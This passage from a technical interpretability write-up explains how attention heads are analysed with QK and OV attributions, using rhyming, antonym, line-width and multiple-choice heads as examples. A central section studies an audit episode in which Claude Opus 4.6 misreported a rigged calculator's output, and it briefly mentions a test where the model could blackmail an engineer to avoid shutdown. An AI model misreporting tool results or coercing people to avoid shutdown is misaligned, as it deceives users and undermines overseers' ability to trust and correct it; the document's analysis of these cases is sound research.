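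A query-side bias paired with a key-side feature raises or lowers the head's attention to tokens with that feature, whatever the current token is. When Kamath and colleagues changed the aunt's name to "Mary Sue", they found that the query-side bias interacted with general name features, which suggests that the heads tend to attend to names in any context. For a given query, a key-side bias adds the same amount to every position's score, normalization aside, and softmax cancels that shared amount. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) subtracts the mean activation before training its feature dictionary, which keeps this shared part out of the feature pairs.

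The table below uses invented numbers, already divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$. A head at the word "gleam" can read from three earlier tokens. In the query, a feature for an "ee" sound has an activation of 2. At the newline after "dream", a feature for "newline after an 'ee' sound" has an activation of 1.5. The weights give this pair a coefficient of 1, so it contributes 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 3 to the attention score.

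| Query side × key side | Newline after "dream" | Newline after "night" | Comma |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ee" sound × sound before the token | 3.0 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Bias × kind of token | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| "ee" sound × bias | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| All terms with an error | −0.4 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| **Score** | **3.5** | **1.0** | **0.0** |
| **Weight after softmax** | **0.90** | **0.07** | **0.03** |

Without the rhyming pair, the score of the newline after "dream" would be 0.5 and its weight would fall from 0.90 to 0.31. Deleting the third row would leave all three weights unchanged. At the newline after "night", most of the score comes from error terms, so the feature pairs explain little of why the head attends there.

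### Crediting an edge to a head

A list of feature pairs explains why one head attended to one position. To find out whether that attention affected the output, researchers also need to know which heads carried each edge of the graph.

This is difficult in a graph built from transcoders because an edge can span many layers. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a path can pass through any of the heads or go straight along the residual stream, so it has 13 options at each layer. Over ten layers, that makes about 138 billion paths, before counting the token positions at which a path could stop.

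Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between features in adjacent layers. An edge can then pass through several heads side by side, but never through a chain of them. Each edge is the sum of a part that attention carries, a part that goes through the MLP and a part that stays in the residual stream. In the notation used so far, the attention part is

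$$\sum_{h} a_s\,a_t \left(f_s\,W_{OV}^{h}\,f_t^{T}\right) \alpha^{h}_{ts},$$

where $\alpha^{h}_{ts}$ is the weight that head *h* at the target's position places on the source's position. Each term of the sum is the loading of one head, which depends on what the head copies as well as on its attention weight.

To explain an edge, the researchers can pick the heads with the highest loadings and read those heads' QK attributions at the edge's two positions. The drawback is that edges through the MLP are no longer linear, as they were with transcoders, so they may be hard to interpret or hold only for the prompt under study. Kamath and colleagues accepted this because the alternatives they tried let errors build up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph.

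Sometimes an edge depends on so many heads that listing them explains little. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) used extra training to make the attention in GPT-2, a small older model, much sparser. Accounting for 90% of an average edge took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key positions in the sparse version than in the ordinary one. However, these simpler explanations describe a model that the researchers had altered to make it easier to explain.

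### From "gleam" back to "dream"

Luger and colleagues found the rhyming head while looking for induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If token B followed token A earlier in a text and A appears again, an induction head attends from the second A to the earlier B and makes the model more likely to write B. The second stage of the Aunt Sally circuit works this way.

HeadVis, their tool for inspecting heads, opens with a scatter plot of all heads in the model. One available axis is an induction score, which is a head's average attention weight on exact repetitions of this kind in ordinary text. After choosing a head, researchers browse passages where it attends strongly and see where each token attends. They can then request QK and OV attributions for any pair of tokens, based on a dictionary of 10 million features. Luger and colleagues have published the interface and a demonstration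 that covers some heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku and all heads of the open model Gemma 3 1B. Anyone who wants live attributions for another model has to build that part themselves.

In one passage, the head behaved like an induction head at "I'm", where it attended to the token after an earlier "I'm". But its strongest attention was at "gleam", a word that hadn't occurred before. From both tokens of "gleam", the head attended to the newline after "dream".

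The QK attributions explain the match through their strongest pair, a query-side feature labelled "-ea sound at line end" and a key-side feature labelled "newline after an 'ee' sound". The rhyming head works like an ordinary induction head, which would pair "current token is X" with "token after X", except that it matches a sound instead of a token.

OV attribution splits the head's output into contributions from pairs of features, just as QK attribution splits the head's attention score. Each pair joins a feature at the attended token to a feature that the head's output promotes at the query token. The strongest pair links "current token is a newline" to "say a newline", as in a head that copies tokens literally.

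Together, the two circuits show that the head detects when the latest word rhymes with the end of an earlier line, and raises the probability that the current line ends there too. The explanation "the model looks back to 'dream' to find a rhyme" would fit the attention pattern but be wrong about what the head contributes, because the model has already written "gleam".

Other heads attend to almost the same places for other purposes. The two heads in Gemma2 9B, for example, influence which rhyme the model writes. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025) describes a head in Llama 3.2 that attends to the word the model has to rhyme with. The vectors this head writes decode to tokens that sound roughly like that word, so the head appears to copy the word's sound. When the researchers set the outputs of this head and two similar heads to zero, the model could not produce a single rhyming token.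 Leaving any one of the three heads intact restored the model's original ability to rhyme.

That experiment is stronger causal evidence than anything Luger and colleagues offer for the rhyming head in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They report no intervention on the head, and their published attributions come from one pair of tokens in one passage. The attributions also leave out an earlier step. Some component in a lower layer must have brought the information about the "ee" sound from "dream" to the newline, as the heads that Ma and Rui found do in Gemma-3-27B.

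The attributions would still be useful for checking a text explanation of the activation at "gleam". Suppose the explanation read, "The line rhymes with 'dream' and is about to end." The "say a newline" feature would support the claim that the line is about to end. The QK pair and the attention to the newline after "dream" would support the claim about rhyme, as long as "rhymes with" is taken to mean that the words rhyme, not that the model aimed for a rhyme.

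### The opposite of "petit"

The rhyming head matches two tokens by a shared property. In an antonym prompt from Kamath and colleagues, the information also changes as it moves between tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes 'Le contraire de "petit" est "' ("The opposite of 'small' is") with "grand" ("large"). The earlier attribution graph for this prompt had edges from features for "small" to features for "large", but it didn't show what turned one into the other. The researchers had guessed that special heads invert the meaning, but they couldn't confirm this or explain what would trigger those heads.

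The head loadings showed that a limited group of heads carries these edges. The QK attributions for these heads included "opposite" features on the query side and adjective features on the key side. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features, the model became much less likely to answer "grand" and began to produce near-synonyms of "petit", such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the adjective features had a similar but smaller effect.

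After the intervention, the model kept the meaning of "small" but stopped inverting it. This is better evidence than a list of pairs alone, because if the intervention had only disrupted the heads, unrelated words would have been just as likely.

A separate analysis, *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, examined the OV matrices of such heads. It found directions that the matrices reverse without much change in length, as one would expect of an inverting head. Attempts to confirm this by manipulating the directions were inconclusive. The reversal would explain how a head produces an opposite, and the QK attributions help explain why it does so in this prompt.

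### Two labels for every pair

The arithmetic of QK attribution doesn't involve any text. Words enter when a person or a model labels the features, and every feature pair needs two labels. A sentence that covers both circuits of a head needs four. If each label were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, all four would be right only 41% of the time. (The 80% is an invented figure.)

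Labels can be wrong even for simple subjects. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, where they could check a feature on every possible input. One feature responded to additions of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, but they had first taken it to represent sums ending in 5 because of the text that tended to follow it. The two labels suggest different mechanisms because one describes the result of a calculation and the other describes its inputs. They expect such mistakes to be much more common for features about subjects like refusal, where nobody can list all the inputs.

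Other labels are too broad. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, so each feature they would have called "say 'during'" must represent something narrower. They often deal with this by grouping related features by hand under a common label, which makes a graph easier to read but probably loses information.

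Automatic labelling can cover far more pairs. *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* tabulates QK and OV pairs for a middle layer of Gemma 2, with labels that GPT-4o wrote for each feature separately. Each label summarizes the passages in which the feature is active, so it may not mention the property that makes the feature interact with another in a particular head.

The labels on the rhyming head leave it unclear whether the head matches words by sound or by spelling. This example can't settle the question, because "dream" and "gleam" share their last three letters as well as their sound. Luger and colleagues describe the head as matching the "ee" sound, and the key-side label is consistent with that, but the query-side label refers to "-ea". Other words could distinguish the two possibilities. After a line that ends in "dream", a head that matches sounds should respond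 to "theme" and ignore "bread", whereas a head that matches the letters "ea" should do the opposite.

An explanation based only on the strongest pair can also be incomplete, even when both labels are correct. In the "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt, the heads matched "Mary" with the token after the earlier "Mary". They also matched features for the names of aunts and uncles at both positions. Kamath and colleagues found no strong contributions from the cross terms, such as "Mary" paired with the feature for aunts' names, so the two matches contributed separately to the attention on that token. They call even this account "a dramatic oversimplification" because several other pairs contributed.

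### Errors, positions and competing keys

The number of feature pairs is the product of the numbers of active features at the two positions, so with a hundred at each, one head has 10,000 pairs for a single attention score. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* describes an attempt to learn which pairs matter, based on the expectation that most of them only add noise to the score. Kamath and colleagues sort the pairs by size, which works well when a few are much larger than the rest.

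Error terms are harder to deal with because they can be large and have no labels. In an attribution graph, an error node also has no incoming edges, so the trace stops there. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a request for malware with scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, and the researchers couldn't find what triggered the refusal. A QK attribution on such a prompt would still add up to the right score, but most of the sum could be unlabelled. The size of the unlabelled part therefore matters to anyone reading the list, and *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), which splits scores by a different method, reports it.

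The formula also leaves out position. Many models use rotary embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an amount that depends on its token's position. The score then depends partly on the distance between the two tokens, which isn't a feature of either activation. Kamath and colleagues think the basic method extends to such models, but they ignored position in the Aunt Sally case. They note that it could matter if a text mentioned several names with titles, since a name should attend to the title closest to it. Position could also matter for the rhyming head if a poem had several earlier lines ending in "ee".

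In every example here, QK attribution explains a key's score but not its final weight, which also depends on the scores of competing keys. In the invented table, removing the rhyming pair would raise the weight on the newline after "night" from 0.07 to 0.51 without changing any of the contributions listed for that newline. Kamath and colleagues can compute the pairs for every position, including pairs that lower a score, but someone has to look through them by hand to learn why a head didn't attend elsewhere. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" just by scoring A higher than B. They have only examined one query and one key at a time, so they would miss such a rule.

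## A model that ignores a rigged calculator

In one episode from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, two earlier positions in the text held different answers to the same arithmetic problem, and each could influence what the model wrote next. The model gave the user the answer it had apparently worked out itself, but presented it as the output of a tool that had returned a different number. Anthropic's researchers examined the episode with both text explanations and an attribution graph, which is the closest anyone has come so far to publishing a joint check of the two methods.

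### The tool and the system prompt

In Anthropic's automated audits, one model tries to draw concerning behaviour out of another. The auditor can write the other model's system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), play the user, and make up tool outputs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that when a tool returned a wrong or surprising result in these audits, the model sometimes told the user that the tool had returned the expected one.

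In the example the researchers traced, a user gave Opus 4.6 a simple arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code execution tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the system prompt, which they redacted, told the model that users could not see tool outputs, for security reasons, but also instructed it to report results accurately.

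The answer 491 is correct, so it did not harm a user who only wanted the right number. It is false only as a report of what the tool returned. The same behavior would do more harm if the tool had information that the model lacked, such as a bank balance or a laboratory reading.

The behaviour also appeared during training. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training, and misrepresented tool results were among the most common kinds of concerning behaviour it found, although Anthropic describes all of them as occasional. The model was still changing during training, so the review doesn't show how often the released version misrepresents tool results.

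### Two accounts of the same investigation

Anthropic published the system card in February 2026 and the NLA paper in May, and the two describe the investigation in different orders.

In the system card, the researchers first noticed SAE features related to bugs and deception, and asked whether the model was misreporting the result on purpose. They then computed an attribution graph, which suggested what Anthropic calls "a more benign explanation", that two sources of information were competing and the model gave the early answer. They looked at text explanations last, and only for the tokens after the model's answer.

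In the NLA paper, the explanations first suggested that the model calculates 491 in advance and attends back to that stored answer instead of the tool result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then present the graph as a way to validate this. They recommend that others also start with explanations as an easy source of hypotheses, then check those hypotheses with more demanding methods.

Agreement between the explanations and the graph is stronger evidence if the explanations were read first. Someone who finds "491, worked out early" in the explanations then has a claim that the graph could contradict. But it is easy to find the same story in several pages of loosely worded text when the reader already knows what the graph contains. Neither publication makes clear whether the explanations were read before the graph was known.

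Agreement between the system card's text and the NLA explanation also adds little evidence, because the "activation oracles" that wrote the card's text were probably an early form of the NLA or a close relative. Unlike the oracles of Karvonen and colleagues, they were not trained to answer questions. They wrote 256 tokens of free text about each activation, and the sample Anthropic printed, on the rhyming couplet about the carrot, has the same headed paragraphs as an NLA explanation.

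### Did the model have an early answer?

The explanation of the episode contains several claims, and the evidence for them varies widely. The most basic is the content claim that the model had already worked out 491 before it called the tool.

The text alone is weak evidence for this. The AV began as a copy of Opus 4.6, so it can do arithmetic. If an activation contained only the numbers in the problem, the AV could add them up and write "491" even though the model under study had not yet added them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

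The graph is much better evidence. It contained features for "ends with 91" that were active across the original problem, before the tool call. A feature is a fairly simple readout of an activation and can do little calculation of its own, so the model had most likely done the calculation already.

Some doubt remains about what these features represent. The label "ends with 91" fits 191 and 291 as well as 491. The features could also represent the numbers being added instead of the result. Ameisen and colleagues confused the two when they labelled an addition feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers also found the features by tracing back from the output "491", which made them more likely to find features related to 91. They could check the label by running the model on many problems with different numbers but the same ending. Even without that check, the early answer is the best-supported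 part of the explanation.

Attention patterns can provide very little evidence about this claim. They could show that later tokens in the problem attended to the numbers the model needed, which the calculation requires, but they can't show that the model did the calculation.

Another case in the system card makes it more plausible that the model had an answer early. During training, Opus 4.6 sometimes went back and forth between two answers in its written reasoning, which the researchers call "answer thrashing". In one transcript, it repeatedly calculated the area of a triangle as 24 square centimetres, which was correct, but kept writing 48 and gave that as its final answer.

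The researchers used both methods here too. An attribution graph traced the answer back to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model read the problem. The text explanation for a token in the problem statement included "the standard answer is 48". The researchers also had evidence from outside the model, because the training data contained the wrong answer for this problem and training had rewarded the model for giving it.

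The text is more convincing here than in the calculator case. If the oracle had solved the problem itself, it should have written 24. It might still have written 48 from its own memory, since it began as a copy of an early version of Opus 4.6 and could have learned the same wrong answer. The researchers had suspected memorization before they used NLAs on the transcript, so this wasn't a blind test either.

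In both cases the model favoured an answer it had formed while reading the problem over later information. That early answer was correct in one case and wrong in the other, so the model doesn't simply choose whichever number is right.

### Did the final position read from it?

The next claim concerns the route. When the model was about to write its answer, did it take 491 from the original problem?

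The AV has no access to attention patterns, so "attends back to this cached answer" must be an inference, made either by the AV from traces in the activation or by the researchers from comparing explanations at different tokens. A series of explanations that mention 491 from the problem onward would be equally consistent with the model attending back to a cached answer and with it doing the sum again at the end.

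The graph contained two relevant paths to the answer. One began at the "ends in 91" feature in the user's message, and the other at an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output. Both paths cross token positions, so they must pass through attention heads, which makes attention evidence directly relevant to the route.

The NLA reading therefore needs one correction. It describes the model as attending to its early answer *instead of* the tool result, but in the graph the model attended to both, and the early answer had the stronger influence. This difference matters for fixing the behaviour, because a model that never reads the tool's output needs a different remedy from one that gives it too little weight.

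Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the model attends more strongly to the precomputed answer, but it isn't clear whether this refers to the attention weights or to the edges of the graph. The two can differ because a head's contribution also depends on what it copies. The edges are the more likely meaning, because an attribution graph measures something closer to the contributions.

Anthropic built its graphs from weakly causal crosscoders, a relative of SAEs, using the method that Kamath and colleagues developed for tracing attention, so the researchers could have reported more about the route. But neither publication gives the head loadings or QK attributions for this episode. The published diagram is a simplified sketch of the two paths, so it doesn't show whether the model read 491 directly from the user's message or from a copy at a token in between.

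### Did that route determine the answer?

Even if the final position read 491 from the problem, something else might have decided the output. The relevant quantity is the difference between the scores that the model gives the two numbers:

$$D = \text{logit}(491) - \text{logit}(492), \qquad \frac{p(491)}{p(491) + p(492)} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-D}}$$

If the tokenizer splits the numbers, *D* applies to the first token at which they differ. Suppose the early answer adds 5 to *D*, the tool result subtracts 3, and nothing else affects it. Then *D* is 2, and the model prefers 491 with a probability of 0.88. Without the early answer, *D* would be −3 and the probability would fall to about 0.05. Without the tool result, the probability would rise to 0.99. These numbers are invented, but the published account also describes two sources with opposite effects, one stronger than the other.

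The graph supports this account but does not establish it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say attribution graphs use gradients to estimate the causal effect of features on a particular completion. Such estimates can be wrong when the real change is large, such as removing a source altogether. Neither publication reports an intervention on the two routes, and both show a graph for a single episode.

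The benign conclusion has another weakness, because a graph with frozen attention patterns doesn't explain why a head attended to 491. A model that had decided to hide the tool's result could do so by attending more to its own answer and less to the tool's, and the graph would contain the same two paths. A model that took the tool to be broken might also produce them. The two paths alone don't distinguish these possibilities from a simple competition with no decision behind it.

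QK attribution could help with this. Kamath and colleagues used it on a similar problem, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to choose among three dates for the end of World War II. The heads that carried the answer attended to "correct answer" features at the right option. The researchers could shift the model's choice by weakening those features at the right option and adding them at a wrong one.

The same analysis of the calculator episode would list the features that drew attention to the early answer. General features for numbers or results would fit a simple competition between that answer and the tool's output. If "error" features on the tool's output lowered its attention scores, that would suggest the model was rejecting the result as mistaken. Deception features on the query side, at the position where the model was about to answer, would give reason to doubt the benign account.

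### Did the model know that it was misreporting?

The NLA explanations mentioned deception and an awareness of being incorrect only at the token where the model gave the wrong report, not at the tokens before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read this as the model "registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive".

The timing supports them. A model chooses a token using the activation at the position before it. The activation at "491" exists only after the model has chosen 491 and received it as input, so that activation cannot have caused the choice. Any plan to deceive must have been present earlier.

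The system card reports three further pieces of evidence, all from after the answer:

- SAE features for deception, false information and deliberate errors became active on tokens following the corrected number.
- At the token after "491", the activation oracle wrote that "the assistant is attempting to provide a subtly wrong answer" and that it was "about to complete a deceptive response".
- The researchers had the model write the user's next message, and it produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

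Anthropic concludes from this that the model recognized the discrepancy afterwards and interpreted its own behaviour as misleading and even deceptive. The evidence better fits the weaker wording, "registering the discrepancy".

The oracle's phrase "a subtly wrong answer" is one problem, because the arithmetic answer was right and only the report of the tool's output was wrong. The phrase may refer to that report, or the oracle may have detected a general theme of wrongness and filled in the details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to claims that appear at several tokens, so words about deception that appear at only one token in the NLA's output deserve some caution, although the SAE features partly make up for the lack of repetition.

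The system prompt is another possible source of the deception theme. It told the model that users couldn't see tool outputs, and an AV might turn information about hidden outputs into language about deception. The prompt can't be the only source, because it was also present at the earlier tokens, where the explanations didn't mention deception. But it might have influenced how the AV described a simple mismatch.

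The imagined user replies are hard to interpret without a baseline, because people often ask "are you sure?" after a correct answer. A run with the same system prompt and a calculator that isn't rigged would provide a baseline for both these replies and the deception language. If both appeared about as often when the tool really had returned 491, they would not be evidence about the misreport. Neither publication reports such a run.

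The benign reading depends on the fact that the explanations before the answer don't mention a plan to conceal the number, which is weaker evidence than it looks. NLA explanations are incomplete, and the NLA for Opus 4.6 reconstructed activations less well than those for two smaller Claude models. In a separate test, the researchers placed Opus 4.6 in an invented scenario where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, yet the explanations for tokens next to those statements didn't express the suspicion. NLA explanations can evidently omit a thought that the model has written down, so they could also omit a brief plan to conceal a number.

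SAE features support the timing, since the system card reports that the deception features activate on tokens after the answer. But the researchers trained both the SAE and the NLA on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model, so both could miss information that was readable only at another depth.

Attention can't establish that the model knew or believed anything about its report, but it can help test whether the model could have detected a discrepancy. To do so, the model needs information about both 491 and 492 at the same position. Researchers could block attention to the tool result from "491" and the tokens after it, and see whether the deception features weaken. If they did, the features would depend on the tool's output, as expected if they respond to the mismatch. If they didn't, the model might have combined information about the two numbers earlier, or the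 features might have little to do with the tool.

Anthropic has no evidence that the behaviour generalizes to other forms of deception, but considers this a theoretical concern. Earlier research found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly more widely. A model that regularly represents its own reports as deceptive might similarly come to represent itself as deceptive, even if it never planned to deceive.

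### A proposed test: blocking the two routes

The most useful experiment to add would be to cut each route and see what the model answers. Neither publication reports doing this, so what follows is a proposal.

The researchers would start from the position just before the answer, where the model chooses between 491 and 492. In one run, they would stop every head at that position from attending to the tokens in the problem where the "ends in 91" features are active. To do this, they would set the attention scores for those tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. In a separate run, they would do the same for the tokens of the tool result. Each time, they would measure *D*, the lead of 491 over 492, because it can change a good deal without changing the answer.

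| Block attention to | Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Early answer | The model switches to 492 | The model needed this route to answer 491, and the tool result takes over without it. This fits the graph. |
| Early answer | 491 keeps about the same lead | The direct route isn't necessary. The model may be reading a copy of 491 elsewhere, or other heads may be compensating. |
| Early answer | The model gives some other number | The block removed more than the early answer, or the tool result has too little influence to take over. |
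| Tool result | The lead of 491 grows | The tool result was pulling toward 492. This fits the graph. |
| Tool result | The lead stays the same | The tool result wasn't competing at this position. The model may have set it aside earlier. |
| Tool result | The lead shrinks | The model was using the tool result in a way that favoured 491, perhaps because it had noticed the mismatch. |

The last result would be the most surprising, because if the two answers were simply competing, removing one should always make the other more likely. If 491 became less likely when the model could no longer attend to 492, then attending to the wrong number must have been making the model's own answer more likely. That would suggest that the model was rejecting the tool's output, but it wouldn't show whether the model did so to correct an error or to hide one.

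Blocking attention to the early answer also raises a head's weights on everything else, including the tool result, and this increase could partly cause a switch to 492. The researchers could check this by repeating the test and removing the early answer's contribution after softmax instead, which leaves the other weights unchanged.

A more serious problem is that the number may exist in several places. The "ends in 91" features were active at many tokens in the problem, and the model may have copied the number to other tokens as it wrote the tool call and the start of its reply. Blocking one source might change nothing, as with the two copies of the rhyme in Gemma3 27B, so a negative result would mean little until the researchers had also blocked the tokens in between.

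Other heads can also compensate within the same run, so it makes sense to run the calculator test both with and without freezing their patterns, as Kamath and colleagues did for Aunt Sally. Leaving the patterns free shows what the model does when it loses a route, while freezing them shows how much that route contributed in the original run.

Blocking attention to the problem's tokens also hides the numbers to be added, so a changed answer could mean that the model lost either its stored answer or the means to recalculate it. A more precise test would leave attention alone and change only the stored answer. The researchers could replace the "ends in 91" features at those tokens with features for another ending, such as 38, and keep the rest of each activation. If the model reads its answer from those tokens, it should tend to output 438, a number that appears neither in the tool's output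 nor in any correct calculation. If it recalculates at the end, it should still output 491.

These tests would show little on a single transcript, so the researchers would want many problems, with some tools that are off by one, some that are far off and some that are correct. Only Anthropic can run the tests on Opus 4.6, because outside researchers don't have the model's weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released an NLA for Gemma-3-27B, so others could try the whole procedure on that model if they first find a problem on which it also misreports what its tool returned.

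## Three attention heads whose patterns mislead the reader

Cutting the two routes in the calculator episode would show whether the model's answer depended on them, but not what the heads on those routes do in other texts. Most people would start describing a head by looking at where it attends, as Luger and colleagues did for several heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku using HeadVis, their tool for inspecting heads. Three of these heads were harder to describe than their attention patterns suggest. A head that measures the length of lines also does two unrelated jobs. A head that picks answers to multiple-choice questions seems to do something more general. The third head appears to link related names, but it tends to avoid names that belong together, and in one passage it attends to the word "a".

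Researchers were already debating in 2019 how much an attention weight explains, and one side suggested a cause that also applies to the last of these heads.

### The dispute of 2019

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) examined text classifiers with an older design than the transformer. In the paper's main models, a recurrent network reads a text in both directions and produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these hidden states, and the model bases its prediction on that average. Researchers often highlighted the words with the highest weights and presented them as the reason for the prediction.

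Jain and Wallace argued that if this were right, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. The agreement was weak. On six of seven classification datasets, the average rank correlation between the weights and a gradient-based measure was between 0.35 and 0.47. For the other test, they searched for weights $\tilde{\alpha}$ that were as different as possible from the model's own weights $\hat{\alpha}$ but left the prediction almost unchanged:

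$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}}\ \text{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \hat{\alpha}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}),\, \hat{y}(\hat{\alpha})\big) \le \epsilon$$

JSD and TVD both measure how far apart two distributions are. For the classifiers, ε was 0.01. The search often succeeded. In one negative film review, the model put a high weight on "waste", but weights that emphasized "was" gave practically the same prediction.

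Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had bypassed the trained part of the model that computes the weights and chosen new weights separately for each text. The average film review in the data has 179 tokens and the prediction is a single number, so it isn't surprising that many sets of weights produce it. Wiegreffe and Pinter also held that attention provides one explanation among several, so finding another doesn't make it false.

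Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to match the original's predictions across a dataset while attending differently. This worked, but the weights could change considerably less freely than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had suggested. The new weights were also of little use in a simpler network that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, this network had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) of 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights on all words, and 0.700 with the new weights. The original weights were also clearly better on two of the other three datasets, so they contained information about which words matter.

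Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention's use as an explanation depends on whether the explanation must be plausible to a reader or faithful to how the model reached its prediction. They agreed that anyone looking for the one faithful explanation should be cautious about attention.

Jain and Wallace suspected that the hidden states caused the problem. The state at "waste" can contain information from every other word in the review, so a high weight there doesn't mean "waste" itself mattered. In simpler models that averaged the word vectors without mixing them first, the correlations rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 on the classification datasets. Transformers have the same problem, because every layer after the first attends to activations that earlier heads have already mixed.

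### A line-width head with two other jobs

Some texts, such as source code and email archives, break their lines at a fixed width. To predict a line break, a model has to estimate that width, count the characters in the current line, and work out whether the next word fits. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Features at each newline represent the length of the line that just ended. Some attention heads compare this length with the current character count, and attend strongly to the newline when the current line is nearly full.

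Luger and colleagues looked at one of the early heads that compute the line's length. As expected, it attends from a newline to the previous newline. In ordinary text, it also attends from "776" to "1" when the tokenizer splits the year 1776 into those two pieces, and it often attends between the pieces of a long word, for example from "ability" back to "interpret" in "interpretability". Most of the activity they saw was one of these three kinds.

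The three groups might still reflect a single job, since different tokens can produce similar queries and keys. To check this, the researchers took the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs with the largest outputs and plotted each set with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. The groups formed separate clusters in all three plots. This doesn't prove that the jobs are separate, because the directions of greatest variation may have no effect on the attention score, and the researchers use PCA only to generate hypotheses. A more direct test, which they haven't done yet, would be to build three heads that each do one of the jobs and together reproduce the original head's output.

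A neuron in an MLP writes along a single direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to distinguish them. A head can write in many directions, so later layers can distinguish a year from a line width using this head's output alone. One head can therefore do unrelated jobs without interference, and it may need several descriptions, each with a condition for when it applies. For example, "this head measures line width" is a good description at a newline but is false at "776".

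In the year behaviour, the head attends from the last three digits to the "1", but strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. Luger and colleagues found this limit by trying different years in a fixed prompt, and they don't explain why the head stops there. If the limit is left out, the behaviour looks like the easiest of the three to put into words, and QK attributions supported that simpler description by pairing a "current token is 1" feature on the key side with a feature for the three-digit token on the query side.

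The sentence is therefore wrong for 13 of the 1,000 years from 1000 to 1999. If all years were equally common, someone who checked 50 at random would have a 52% chance of missing every exception. Browsing passages where the head is active is even less reliable, because nothing marks a year that the head doesn't attend to. QK attributions can also miss exceptions, since they explain the score of one pair of tokens and don't give a rule for other pairs. The sweep worked because there are only a thousand years to try, but most things that text explanations describe have too many possible inputs to list.

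### A head for more than multiple choice

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the year World War II ended, giving the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The heads that carried the answer "B" attended to "correct answer" features at the 1945 option, and changing those features shifted the model's choice.

QK attributions showed that a constant bias on the query side made these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and that query-side features for being about to answer a multiple-choice question strengthened this tendency. The OV circuit then copied the letter of the attended option to the output. The researchers couldn't establish how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

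The pattern, the features and the intervention in this experiment would all support a description such as "this head selects the right option in a multiple-choice question." But Kamath and colleagues warned that they label each head by its role on the prompt under study and don't expect it to have only that role on other prompts.

Luger and colleagues then examined one of these heads on ordinary text. None of the passages where it was most active contained a multiple-choice question, which is unsurprising because such questions are rare in the data and a whole head is unlikely to be dedicated to them. The attention patterns gave only a vague idea of what the head does, and PCA showed one continuous cloud instead of separate clusters.

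The attributions were more useful. In a programming function that classifies sentiment and a dialogue between two speakers, the head again copied what was stored at the attended token. It responded to key-side features for content the model had marked as relevant and to query-side features for being about to produce content that matched the mark. But the features were completely different in each case. For example, the query feature for multiple choice was never active together with the key feature for sentiment. The head could therefore have one general job or several narrow ones that happen to look alike.

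To decide between these, the researchers compared features before and after the head's key weights, $W_K$, had transformed them:

$$\cos(f_a, f_b) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(f_a W_K,\, f_b W_K)$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Suppose activations had only two entries and the key weights added them. The features (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but both would produce the key 1, so the head would give them the same attention score for any given query.

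Something like this happens in the real head. The features closest to "correct answer" after the transformation also represented some kind of relevant content, though they were nearly perpendicular to the "correct answer" feature in the residual stream. The same was true on the query side. But in the line-width head, the features most strongly connected to a year feature were all about years.

This is fairly good evidence that the head does one general job, which limits what its attention can confirm. Suppose a text explanation is that the model attends to option B because B is correct. Attention from this head would support the claim that B has been marked in some way. But the head responds similarly to other marks of relevance, so evidence that B is marked as correct would have to come from the features at B.

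Luger and colleagues suspect that the head has a single function, but they aren't fully convinced, partly because they don't yet have a text description that a person or a grader model could check against every example.

Such a description would have to be specific enough to be proved wrong. "The head attends to relevant content" is too loose, because someone who can see the attended token can usually think of a reason it is relevant. "The head attends from the last three digits of a year to the 1" is specific enough, and it fails at 1987. A useful description of the answer-selection head would let a grader predict the attended token from the text alone, and also where the head should not attend.

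### The item that does not belong

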